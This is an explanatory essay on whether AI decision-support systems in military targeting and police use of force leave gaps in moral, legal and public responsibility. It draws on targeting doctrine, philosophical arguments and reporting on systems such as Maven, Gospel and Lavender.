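# Responsibility gaps from AI decision support in use-of-force decisions

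## What AI decision support does in decisions to use force

An AI decision-support system (AI-DSS) is software that uses AI to analyse data and recommend or rank options, leaving the formal decision to a human. Armed forces use these systems to find and rank possible targets, and police forces use them to raise alarms about weapons and wanted people. Philosophers, lawyers and soldiers disagree about who, if anyone, is responsible when somebody dies because a recommendation was wrong.

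Suppose AI decision-support software flags a building as an enemy command post. An analyst confirms the finding, a military lawyer clears the strike, a commander approves it, and an aircrew destroys the building, which turns out to be a family's home. The analyst relied on the software, the lawyer relied on the analyst's facts, and the commander relied on both the analyst and the lawyer. The engineers who built the software never chose a target. This raises the question of who is responsible for the deaths.

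The commander who signed the order may bear responsibility, or everyone in the chain may bear some share. It is also possible that nobody does, or nobody to a degree that fits the loss of a family. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when serious harm occurs and no person can fairly bear responsibility for it to the degree the harm seems to call for. Andreas Matthias and Robert Sparrow made the idea well known in the 2000s with arguments about learning machines and autonomous weapons. The problem is a little different with an AI-DSS, because a person did make the decision.

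### Advice and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. With an AI-DSS, a person has to act between the software's output and the attack. The same image classifier could be used in either system. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, American commanders make this distinction between AI that supports the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, and AI that controls it.

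For years the international debate on military AI, including talks at the United Nations, concentrated on autonomous weapons. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, argue that this focus overshadowed other military uses of AI that might matter more. They add that computerised decision support is decades old. The older tools follow fixed rules and return the same output for the same input, such as a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Newer tools extract statistical patterns from large datasets, and people often cannot follow how the input led to the output. An officer can check the range figure by redoing the calculation by hand, but has to find other evidence to check a learned model's identification of a building as a command post.

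Nadibaidze and colleagues also warn that the word "support" presumes the software helps the person using it, when sometimes the software seems to diminish the human role instead. They keep the term because it is widely used, but leave open whether it fits.

The distinction between advising and acting may also be changing. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine, which it has not published. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) summarises internal documents that Bloomberg saw. According to these documents, the existing rules assume that a human operator starts each action, while under the revision AI would start some steps with a human supervising. A defence official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets on their own.

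### The six phases of targeting

Approving a strike is the last part of a long staff process, and staffs usually start using the software well before then. The fullest public account is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), which sets out a six-phase Joint Targeting Cycle. Staffs may work on several phases at once. The names and roles below are from 2018, and some details have surely changed since. The *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) mentions 50 revised definitions among the updates that US Air Force targeting doctrine takes from the joint publication.

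1. Commander's Objectives, Targeting Guidance, and Intent. The joint force commander, who leads an operation that combines several services, sets priorities and the criteria for identifying targets. The commander also decides who else may validate targets or approve the final list. AI matters little here, but these choices settle what analysts, and later the software, will look for.

2. Target Development and Prioritization. Intelligence staff study possible targets, and the component commanders, who lead the air, land and maritime forces, nominate targets for the joint lists. This is a main point of entry for AI. Software sifts satellite images, drone video and intercepted communications, flags objects or people that match a pattern, and ranks them. The best-known systems, Israel's Gospel and Lavender and the American Project Maven, owe most of their fame to this kind of work. In the example,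 the family's home becomes a "command post" here, and here the analyst confirms it.

3. Capabilities Analysis. Planners match the available weapons to the target. Software can estimate what each weapon would do and how many civilians it might harm. Those estimates then feed the judgement of proportionality, the rule of war that forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated.

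4. Commander's Decision and Force Assignment. The commander, or a delegate, approves the prioritised list, and component staffs assign aircraft or other forces to the targets on it. The staff judge advocate, the commander's lawyer, advises on the law of war and the rules of engagement. People make this decision, though they make it from a file that software may have helped to fill.

5. Mission Planning and Force Execution. Units plan the details and crews carry out the attack. AI comes in again, to recognise and track objects in live video. For targets that nobody had scheduled, staffs run a compressed sequence (find, fix, track, target, engage) inside this phase.

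6. Combat Assessment. Analysts judge what the attack achieved, and commanders decide what to do next. If the analysts record a destroyed command post, the error may never come to light.

The commander's approval in phase 4 and the lawyer's advice both depend on work from phases 2 and 3, where AI can contribute most. A civil-military staff section also has the task of identifying civilian concerns and advising on the protection of civilians. In principle, several people could therefore catch a mistaken flag before an attack.

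How much each of them can do depends heavily on time. Deliberate targeting, in which staffs schedule attacks on known targets, leaves time to review the evidence again. Dynamic targeting, which normally falls within the current 24-hour period, leaves less. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, made with the AI Now Institute, follows an invented case of dynamic targeting. A man's phone enters a monitored area and sends a text message, which software translates as containing the words "launching soon". The analyst does not speak the dialect, and the duty translator is unavailable. A risk-scoring system gives the man seven out of ten, the threshold at which it classes people as enemy fighters. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips part of it, and confirms the score. Command quickly approves the next step, a surveillance drone. Airwars bases the story on technology already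 in use. It illustrates how the checks could weaken, but it is not evidence of how often they do.

Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their campaign against Iran, an average tempo of one every 86 seconds. This average does not show how long anyone spent on each target, since many teams work in parallel and planners may have prepared much of the list long before the campaign.

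Many AI-DSS are not used to select targets. In *Beyond Targeting*, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, criticises public discussion of these systems as vague and offers two worked examples: resupplying artillery units with ammunition, and planning daily air sorties, which has run on a 72-hour timeline for decades. CSET's analysts think AI-DSS could make both faster, with fewer staff, while preserving quality and human judgement.

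Police use of force follows a shorter chain, with no lawyer to clear the decision and no staff to develop a target. A camera system classifies an object in someone's hand as a gun and raises an alert. A reviewer may or may not look at the image, and a dispatcher sends officers. An officer on the scene, who has heard over the radio that there is a gun but may not have seen the image, decides alone within seconds whether to draw or fire.

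### Knowledge and control

Whether AI decision support excuses anyone depends on two conditions that philosophers and lawyers usually attach to blame. The first is knowledge, meaning that the person knew what they were doing or could reasonably have foreseen the result. The second is control, meaning that the person could have acted otherwise and that doing so would have made a difference. Someone who meets both conditions and does wrong without justification is culpable, or blameworthy.

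In the bombing example, control and knowledge were divided among several people. The commander had full formal control, since a refusal would have stopped the strike, but knew the building only through other people's summaries. The analyst saw more of the evidence but perhaps had only minutes to weigh it. The engineers understood the model better than either, but they knew nothing about the building, and their control ended when they delivered the software. A writer for The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, describes a commander who has ninety seconds to decide and must answer for AI recommendations that they "neither built nor reviewed, and cannot fully audit".

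Ignorance is not always an excuse, however. A driver who never looks at the road is still to blame for hitting a pedestrian they did not see. Similarly, an officer may be culpable for the result if they could have asked for a second source and did not bother, or if they agreed to rely on a system knowing that nobody could check it. Knowledge and control also come in degrees, and much of the dispute about AI-DSS concerns how much of each is enough.

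### Four kinds of gap

Blame is only one meaning of responsibility. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four meanings and find a possible gap in each. They also hold that a sufficiently complex arrangement of people and fairly simple software can create a gap, even if the machines don't learn or act on their own. Their scheme therefore suits decision support better than arguments built around autonomous machines do.

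The culpability gap concerns blameworthiness for wrongdoing, the kind of responsibility that requires intention, knowledge or control. It arises when AI makes outcomes so hard to predict or prevent that people who contributed to a wrong have legitimate excuses. In the example, the family dies, and the analyst, the lawyer and the commander can each show that they could not reasonably have foreseen the mistake. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can regularly escape blame have less reason to take care, that victims are less likely to receive compensation, and that the public may look for a scapegoat.

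Moral accountability is the duty to explain one's reasons to other people, whether or not they are considering punishment. A gap arises when someone cannot give that explanation, as when a doctor cannot tell a patient why an AI system reached a diagnosis. Similarly, a commander might be able to tell surviving relatives only that the system ranked their house highly.

Public accountability is more formal. The political scientist Mark Bovens defines it as a relationship in which an official must explain and justify conduct to a forum that can ask questions and pass judgement, and the official may face consequences. Computerisation weakens it by shifting discretion from officials who deal with the public to programmers and data analysts, often at private firms, whose work outsiders rarely see. For instance, a parliamentary committee might ask why the building was on the target list, and officials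 might reply that the reasons lie in a contractor's proprietary model.

The active responsibility gap concerns duties to prevent future harm. Designers, commanders and operators may be unaware of these duties, or may know of them but be unable or unwilling to carry them out. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give a military example of the second case, in which soldiers know they must use a new AI-based weapon lawfully but lack the training to do so or the strength to resist pressure from superiors. The equivalent in decision support is an analyst who knows that every nomination needs checking but stops checking when a superior demands more targets by evening.

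Any of these gaps can exist without the others, so a remedy for one may not close the rest. A commander might explain everything to an inquiry and lose their post over it, which closes the public accountability gap. That commander might still have known too little to deserve blame. An analyst might be plainly culpable but never be questioned, because nobody outside the unit learns that the building was a home.

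### Many hands, and a human in the loop

Large organisations had trouble assigning responsibility long before they had AI. In 1980 Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", which Bovens later developed. When many people each contribute a little to an outcome, it is difficult to find anyone responsible for the whole. Investigators may be unable to reconstruct who did what, and better records would help with that. But even with perfect records, each person's contribution might be too small or too excusable to make them responsible for the result.

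An AI decision support system adds people to the chain of decisions, including those who labelled the training data and whoever decided that a score of seven should count as hostile. It also adds steps that nobody can fully explain. Some philosophers hold that a group can still be responsible as a whole, even where it would be unfair to blame its members. If so, an air force might owe a victim's family an answer that no individual in it owes. Whether an institution's apology and payment can substitute for blaming a person is also disputed.

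Governments tend to answer these worries with the phrase "human in the loop", meaning that a person must approve each action before it happens. (With a human *on* the loop, the system proceeds unless a supervisor intervenes.) DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, cites technology companies among those who link the arrangement to accountability; IBM, for example, presents it as a way to make sure that a person answers for what an AI system does. Similarly, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that "AI is not making lethal decisions", as KTVZ reported, and President Donald Trump gave Time magazine much the same assurance in April 2026, according to Good Morning America (2026). However, Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, treats the supposed policy requirement for a human in the loop of such weapons as a myth.

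The assurance that a human makes the decision is true of decision support almost by definition. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a study of drone swarms for soldiers and first responders, Longo (2026) argues that people must be able to understand, contest and answer for what the system does, from design through to review, not just be present. In the example, the commander's signature puts a human in the loop whatever the commander knew. To apply Longo's test, an investigator would have to find out what the analyst could see on the screen, whether anyone could have refused without repercussions, and who had to explain the strike afterwards.

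## The philosophical argument that AI advice leaves a responsibility gap

Philosophers developed the responsibility-gap argument for machines that act without anyone's approval. Part of it fails when software only advises, because a person can still reject its advice. The part that still applies mostly concerns what that person could have known.

### Matthias on machines that learn

Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts from an ordinary rule for dividing responsibility between manufacturers and operators. The manufacturer specifies what a device does in normal use, and an operator who then switches it on accepts responsibility for the results. If the device departs from the specification, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, unless the candle exploded, in which case the candle maker is. Matthias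 thinks the rule is fair because it assigns responsibility to whoever had control.

Learning machines break this rule. One of his examples is a lift system that keeps adapting to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, since the system had changed its own parameters after installation. Nor was it a defect, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Reduced to premises, the argument runs:

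1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they know the relevant facts and have enough control over it.
2. The makers and users of some learning machines cannot predict what those machines will do in a particular case, and so lack that control.
3. Society will go on using these machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.
4. Therefore some harms will occur for which nobody is responsible.

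Developers may freeze a targeting model before delivery so that, unlike the lift, it doesn't keep learning in use. Premise 2 still has some force for a frozen model. Matthias points out that nobody can inspect a neural network to see what it has learned, and that people can only test it and observe its outputs.

### Sparrow on weapons

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and its orders were clear. Sparrow asks who could be tried for the crime.

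The programmers have a defence if they warned the buyer that the system might attack the wrong targets. Even without a warning, they could not control what the system learned later, and Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands off target. Sparrow accepts this for existing weapons, but thinks it becomes unfair once a machine really chooses its own targets. That leaves the machine, and he argues that nobody can punish a thing that cannot suffer. He then adds a moral premise about war:

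5. In a just war, it must be possible to hold someone responsible for the deaths, above all those of civilians.
6. When a sufficiently autonomous weapon kills, the programmer and the commander lacked control and the machine is not a fit object of punishment, so nobody is responsible.
7. Therefore it is wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow defends premise 5 partly on grounds of respect. He argues that killing people when nobody will answer for it treats them like vermin, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He also makes the practical argument that courts cannot prosecute war crimes without identifiable culprits. He accepts that war produces accidents for which nobody is responsible, but he objects to a weapon that *typically* makes it impossible to hold anyone responsible.

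### What changes when a person decides

Sparrow concedes that human approval of every use of lethal force would avoid his dilemma "in the short-to-medium term", although he expects the speed of combat to eventually force people out of these decisions. A commander who can refuse a strike has the control that the commander in his dilemma lacks.

It is harder to say whether a person who relies on AI advice knows enough to be held responsible. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot whose software turns radar data into icons marked friend or foe. The pilot fires at an icon that the software has mislabeled. Sparrow asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible, and leaves the question open.

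Matthias has less confidence in human checking. He rejects the idea that an expert should verify each diagnosis made by software that detects lung cancer from microscope images, because the software is meant for places that have no expert and would be unnecessary if one were available. More generally, he thinks supervision fails when the machine has better information than its operator.

This transfers only partly to targeting, because an officer can often check a recommendation against different evidence. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) gives an example in which an opaque system flags an unarmed man as a threat. A reviewer watches the video, sees no weapon, and rejects the flag without needing to know why the system was wrong. But the example works because a weapon is visible. If a system uses a man's phone records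 to score him as a likely member of an armed group, video of him walking down a street may do little to show whether the score is right.

So the argument needs rebuilding for advice. A version that takes the human decision seriously would be:

1. A person who approves a mistaken strike is culpable only if they knew, or could reasonably have found out, that the recommendation was wrong.
2. Sometimes nobody in the chain could have found out in time, because the grounds were opaque and there was no independent evidence.
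3. The developers could not have foreseen that particular error either.
4. Relying on the system was reasonable anyway.
5. Therefore nobody is culpable for the deaths.

The argument depends most on premise 4. If relying on the AI's advice was unreasonable, somebody is to blame for doing so. But if it was reasonable, the deaths start to look like a tragic accident, and it is less obvious that there is a responsibility gap.

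### Whose judgement was it?

In *Owning Decisions*, Zeiser (2024) argues that a responsibility gap can arise even without an error. Zeiser separates the question of who is to blame from the question of whose decision it was. A lenient judge's sentences belong to her in the sense that they express her leniency, which Zeiser calls attributability. A gap in attributability opens when a tool brings in values that significantly affect the outcome and that the user has not endorsed.

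His example is Susan, a recruiter who values specialist skills, team spirit and a gender balance, and who is wary of workaholics. She uses software to rank applicants, but doesn't know exactly how it weighs work experience against education or how it accounts for diversity. If she follows the ranking without understanding the reasons for it, she formally makes the hire, but part of the judgement isn't hers, even if the candidate is excellent. She needs some insight into the software's priorities before the choice can express her own, even if the two happen to match.

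Zeiser thinks that restricting software to facts helps avoid this but doesn't fully work. He distinguishes prescriptive systems, which recommend an action, from descriptive ones, which report something such as "this mole is potentially cancerous" and leave the treatment to the doctor. Developers of descriptive systems still have to choose what to measure, which data to collect and what standard of fairness to apply, and these choices reflect values too.

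### A commander and a score of seven

In a hypothetical case from Airwars, a system classes anyone who scores seven out of ten or above as an enemy fighter. A commander using such a system might see that a man scored seven, be unable to reconstruct how the score was calculated, and approve a strike on him.

The score and its cut-off depend on value judgments, although the score looks like a plain fact. Whoever set the cut-off at seven judged how many civilians it is acceptable to mistake for fighters in order to miss fewer fighters. Someone also decided what counts as a fighter in the training data, including whether a man who drives fighters around is one. The commander might have wanted a cut-off of nine for a man at home with his children. By Zeiser's test, this leaves a responsibility gap even if the man really is a fighter.

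Now suppose the commander chose a cut-off of nine, knows from tests how often the system misclassifies civilians at that level, and insists on a second source. The score is as opaque as before, but the commander has now made most of the important value judgements. Opacity makes unendorsed values harder to notice, but it does not create the gap by itself. This helps the case for two of Zeiser's remedies, letting users see and endorse a tool's values and letting users set them. He expects less from current methods of explaining AI outputs. A heat map can show which part of an image influenced a model's output, but not whether it was reasonable for that part to influence it.

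This gap may be fairly modest, because commanders have always relied on analysts whose standards they didn't choose. Zeiser admits that everyone outsources some judgement, but replies that machine learning involves many informal choices that developers never write down. Intelligence work does too, although a commander can ask the analyst about them.

Carelessness is also a character trait. A commander who accepts a score of seven without question shows that they put speed ahead of checking, and Zeiser himself thinks that how carefully people establish facts reveals a lot about their character. The decision to strike on so little evidence therefore belongs to the commander, even if the judgement that the man was a fighter does not.

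Soldiers are supposed to follow rules of engagement, not their private values. Zeiser leaves open which decisions call for this kind of ownership. In war, the best candidate is probably proportionality, since no formula determines how many civilian lives a military advantage is worth.

None of this excuses the commander. Zeiser says that a person who cannot explain a decision because they relied on a black box may still deserve blame for negligence.

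### Perhaps too many people are responsible

Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* (2024) argues that AI produces an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. He uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck. The driver did nothing wrong, but it would be callous of him to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes them an answer, even if he can say only that he did his best and failed. Kiener argues more generally that anyone who causes or contributes to a harm, and who had a duty to guard against that type of harm, is answerable for it even if they were not at fault.

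Many people meet this condition when AI causes harm. Kiener's examples involve self-driving cars, where engineers, testers, regulators and users all contribute. In the bombing of the family home, the developers, the analyst, the lawyer and the commander would each owe the surviving relatives an answer. Kiener holds that several people can each be fully answerable for the same death, although those who contributed less may have a weaker obligation to explain themselves. The problem is then practical, because nobody can call all these people to answer and picking out a few is arbitrary. Kiener proposes that someone volunteer to answer, an idea close to proxy responsibility.

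The obvious objection is that Kiener is discussing a different kind of responsibility. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* observes that writers in this debate use the word differently, with Sparrow mainly concerned with punishment and Kiener with the duty to explain and justify. The relatives could therefore hear four sincere explanations and still find nobody culpable.

Kiener replies by asking why anyone would need blame once there is a fair system for holding people answerable, and he allows blame whenever an inquiry uncovers fault. John Danaher, another philosopher, cites evidence that people want to punish someone after serious harm, but this doesn't show that anyone deserves punishment. Sparrow's worry about prosecutions is a better reason for blame, since a duty to explain oneself may do little to deter recklessness. Kiener's case also depends on the system existing, and relatives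 in a war zone would find it very hard to question the air force that bombed them.

### Relying on the tool is a choice

In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter published by an American defence institute, Filler disputes premise 4. Filler compares trusting an algorithm without questioning it to ordering fires on an unverified report. Filler argues that a commander who cannot explain when a system is reliable should not delegate lethal action to it, and that any accountability gap therefore results from a deliberate or negligent institutional choice, which the technology does not excuse.

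Filler fears that leaders will use machine outputs as "moral insulation". If enough computation, confidence scores and validation steps separate them from the killing, they may come to feel that someone or something has authorised it on technical grounds, and stop treating it as their own act.

Simple arithmetic supports this side of the debate. Suppose tests show that 5% of a system's recommendations are wrong, and a commander approves 200 of them with no further checks. Anyone can foresee about ten mistakes, though not which recommendations will be wrong. Matthias too quickly dismisses statistical knowledge because it cannot rule out error in a given case. The error rate lets whoever adopted the policy foresee its results, even if it is little use to someone deciding about one house. One objection is that somebody must first have measured the error rate under realistic conditions, but failing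 to measure it may itself be culpable.

A harder problem for Filler is that explaining where a gap came from does not close it. Suppose a ministry buys an opaque system, headquarters allows three minutes per review, and a commander has orders to use it. The commander may have a decent excuse. Under Filler's principle that responsibility follows authority, the blame then falls on more senior officials, but there may be a dozen of them who each made a defensible decision over several years, which is the problem of many hands again. Even if an inquiry does find officials to blame, their blame may fall far short of the harm, because negligent procurement is usually a lesser wrong than killing a family.

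Filler also cites the naval captain who loses her command over a collision that happened while she slept. A navy can have good reasons for that rule, but removing her under it doesn't prove that she deserves blame. Filler says that captains lose their posts for failing to build a crew that acts responsibly without them. That makes sense for a captain who trains and supervises the crew, but less sense for an officer who received the software last month and had no part in developing or testing it.

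### Human war already has gaps

The philosopher Patrick Taylor Smith argues against the idea that autonomous weapons create a special problem, because human soldiers also kill people whom their commanders neither ordered nor could have expected them to kill. On opacity, Filler similarly argues that fear, memory and time pressure have always made human decisions in combat hard to reconstruct, and that software can leave a better record. Filler adds that a record only makes a decision traceable, and that a person still has to answer for it.

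This defeats any claim that AI advice is uniquely bad, but not Sparrow's more careful claim about methods that typically leave nobody responsible. Even if deaths for which nobody is responsible already happened occasionally, it would be worse for them to become routine. Filler's own chapter gives a reason to expect an increase. When an organisation splits a lethal decision into data collection, classification, scoring and recommendation, each participant can regard themselves as a technician.

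### From responsibility gaps to control gaps

In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue that the real problem is machines that pose more risk than is morally acceptable, not a responsibility gap. They argue that when an autonomous machine causes harm, either no one is to blame, in which case no blame is missing, or designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame. In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) define a control gap as a mismatch between the causal control an agent exercises and the moral control it should have.

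Both papers are about machines that act, but the idea fits advice fairly well when applied to the commander. A commander can stop any strike but may have no way to tell which ones to stop, which would leave them with a lot of causal control but little moral control. An army can look for this mismatch before anyone dies, and fix it without first settling on a theory of blame.

It still leaves the relatives' question unanswered. If somebody failed to provide adequate control, the question is who, and the answer may again be many people. If nobody failed, because the risk was acceptable, one can ask to whom it was acceptable. When a well-designed bridge collapses in a freak storm, people may reasonably call it an accident, and those who used the bridge had at least benefited from it. The family killed by the bomb got nothing from the targeting system and had no say in it. Calling their deaths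 blameless may be correct, but it needs more justification than calling the bridge collapse an accident.

### Which parts are about concepts and which about facts

*Responsibility gaps and technology* (2024) attributes the problem to how we think about responsibility rather than to any advanced technology. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) goes further, calling the current concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposing two narrower concepts, one about knowledge and one about control.

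Some versions of the claim depend on philosophical questions that data about targeting systems can't settle. One is whether a duty to answer without being at fault is enough, as Kiener thinks, or whether something is still missing when nobody deserves blame. Others are whether a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths, as Sparrow assumes, and whether a decision is less one's own when it rests on values one never endorsed, as Zeiser holds.

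The rebuilt argument about advice is different because it depends heavily on facts. Whether anyone could have caught an error in time depends on the evidence and time available. Whether reliance was reasonable is partly a moral question, but answering it requires knowing the error rate and what the commander had learned about it. Filler's "moral insulation" is a psychological claim that could turn out to be false. Zeiser's gap is defined conceptually, but how often it occurs in war depends on how often commanders approve the scores they receive without questioning them.

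## How a recommendation shapes the decision that a human approves

By the time a commander approves a strike, other people and their software have already determined which targets the commander sees, in what order, with what scores, and how long the commander has to review each one. In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) describes the common view that errors in an AI decision support system are tolerable because a human reviews the output and can correct it.

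Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, doubt that the correction is reliable. Their case study is Israel's reported use of AI decision-support systems since October 2023. They argue that these systems now help to identify, select and nominate targets, which could constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. They also think cognitive bias, system error and speed can distort human oversight.

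The most useful figure for judging how much oversight suffers would be the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers catch in a real targeting cell, but no armed force seems to have published it. The available evidence is less direct, and much of it comes from descriptions of the systems and laboratory experiments.

### What the software puts on the screen

The Maven Smart System is the best publicly documented example of how decision support software presents a choice. The data company Palantir builds it for the Pentagon as part of Project Maven, which began in 2017. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, reconstructs the workflow from public demonstrations and company documents.

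Computer-vision models scan satellite images and live drone video and draw a yellow box around each possible target. An analyst reviews these labels. A user then selects a target, and an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The user can compare these options by time to strike, distance and fuel, order the strike from the same screen, and watch the result. Palantir has more recently added large language models that answer questions in ordinary language, look for patterns across thousands of detections, and suggest courses of action.

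An analyst who sees a box labelled "launcher" has to confirm or reject a claim rather than work out what is in the picture. The analyst may also give less attention to whatever has no box. Researchers who study automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence, distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows bad advice, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because no alert came. The ranked list of weapons narrows the choice further because it leaves out options such as waiting an hour to see who leaves the building, which may be the best option.

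Reviewers can inspect only a little of what a recommendation is based on. Maven drew on 179 data sources at US Central Command in 2024, according to CSIS, and draws on more now. In the AI Now Institute's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, doubts that people who double-check AI output can catch every mistake.

There is a good argument that decision support can also improve human judgement. An analyst who has the drone video and the intercepted call on one map is better placed to notice that they conflict. GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025), a report by the US government's audit office, describes analysts who work across several displays and retype data from one system into another. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, says that people used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing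 it. The retired general Joseph Votel told Task & Purpose that he favours AI in target selection because it processes huge amounts of data much faster than people do.

The software could improve checking if commanders let analysts spend the saved hours on it, rather than asking them for more targets.

### How a legal judgement becomes a number

The test for proportionality, the rule against excessive civilian harm, is what a reasonable commander would conclude in good faith from the information available. There is no formula, so the commander has fairly wide discretion.

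Dorsey mainly argues that armed forces keep translating this judgement into numbers, and that AI-DSS speed up a habit much older than AI. During the Vietnam War, for example, American officials scored the "pacification" of villages with a data system that relied on subjective and sometimes manipulated reports.

In a typical modern strike, software estimates how many civilians are in or near a building. An Israeli military source told The Guardian about an algorithm that reports how many remain as green, yellow or red, "like a traffic signal". A second model combines the estimate with the weapon's blast radius to predict deaths, and staff compare the prediction with a threshold. The American threshold, called the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, was the number of expected civilian deaths above which a more senior officer had to approve the strike. Some operations set it at zero, others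 reportedly at thirty. The Pentagon had dropped the value from its doctrine by 2018, but Dorsey believes the thinking behind it has persisted.

A commander at the end of this process might see "expected deaths: 4, threshold: 10". Legally, the threshold determines only who must approve the strike, but a commander under time pressure might take it to mean that four deaths are acceptable. In a related effect that psychologists call anchoring, people who have seen a number tend to keep their own judgement close to it, even when later information should move them further away.

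A commander who focuses on the casualty estimate can also overlook an earlier duty. The law requires feasible precautions, such as using a smaller weapon or striking at a different hour, before considering whether the remaining harm is excessive. If the building is an office that is empty at night, a daytime strike expected to kill four people may be unlawful however valuable the target is. Prediction models can also leave out harm that is hard to count, such as the effects of secondary explosions or of a hospital losing power.

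Dorsey supports this argument with law and history. It would be stronger with a comparison of commanders who did and did not see a predicted death toll. Casualty estimates can also help protect civilians. With a cut-off of zero, every strike expected to kill a civilian goes to a senior officer, and investigators can compare a written estimate with the actual result. Dorsey accepts that AI-DSS can sometimes help prevent violations. The danger seems greatest when the commander gets the total without the reasoning behind it, because a commander who sees only "4" can't tell that the estimate assumes the upper floor is empty.

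According to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), militaries are rapidly integrating AI into life-and-death decisions, including the weighing of civilian harm.

### Gospel and Lavender

The Israeli military has said little about how its systems work. Much of the public record comes from intelligence officers who spoke to journalists, and the military disputes important parts of it.

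The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends buildings and other structures as targets to an analyst, who decides whether to pass them on. Aviv Kohavi, who headed the Israeli military until 2023, said that the targeting division using the system produced 100 targets a day in the war of May 2021, whereas analysts had previously found about 50 a year in Gaza. By another account, only about 200 of the 1,500 targets that Israel struck in that war came from the Gospel.

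An after-action report by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America found that the Gospel's data had examples of targets but lacked examples of non-targets, because analysts had thrown away the intelligence on sites they had examined and rejected. Software trained that way has little chance to learn what a harmless building looks like. The institute's vice president hoped that the military had since fixed this.

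In 2024 six Israeli intelligence officers described Lavender, which identifies people as potential targets, to +972 Magazine and Local Call, which shared the testimony with The Guardian. They said Lavender had at one point listed up to 37,000 Palestinian men as linked to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The military approved sweeping use of the list after a sample check put its accuracy at 90%. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day, and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". Another defended the practice, saying that a junior militant was not worth the manpower of a full check and that the software's margin of error was acceptable.

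If the 90% accuracy rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the men did not belong on it. Being listed did not mean being attacked, so this is not a count of wrongful deaths. The rate also depends on what the checkers counted as a link to an armed group.

The Israeli military denies using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and says its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) also calls the early reports of reviews lasting seconds "likely incorrect". Citing later Washington Post reporting, it attributes the controversy to the confidence levels Israeli commanders had agreed to accept.

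These accounts can both be partly true, since a directive can require a careful check that some officers skip. But they suggest that different people were responsible. If 20-second reviews were normal, the reviewer's approval reflected little judgment. If commanders chose to accept a low level of confidence, they had decided in advance roughly how many mistakes to tolerate, and a more diligent reviewer applying their standard would still have approved many of them.

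### How fast and how accurate Maven is

Every US combatant command now uses Maven for intelligence and operations, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), and the system has replaced six to ten older ones.

Maven's published daily figures are easy to confuse because some are for targets the software can process and others are for attacks. Slashdot's *US Army Says It Could Acquire Targets Faster With 'Advanced AI'* quotes 404 Media on the 2025 GAO report, in which the Army said it had identified 55 targets a day with AI during a recent deployment and could reach 5,000 with more advanced tools. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Maven, told GZERO Media (2026) that the system could process around 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them.

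The main source on attacks is the *Written Statement for the Record* that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave to a House subcommittee in May 2026. Stanley said that Maven and a related data platform had enabled American forces to strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks in the war with Iran. Manson warns in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that the pace of that campaign was not necessarily due to AI.

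Stanley also says that targeting timelines fell "from days into seconds". Later in the same statement, he says that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region fell from weeks to hours. He may be describing different steps. Neither figure measures how long a person spent checking a target.

There is much less public information about accuracy. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Computer vision has improved a great deal since, and the software might well outperform people in a current test. But no newer comparison with human analysts seems to be public, so outsiders can't say how many of today's nominations are wrong.

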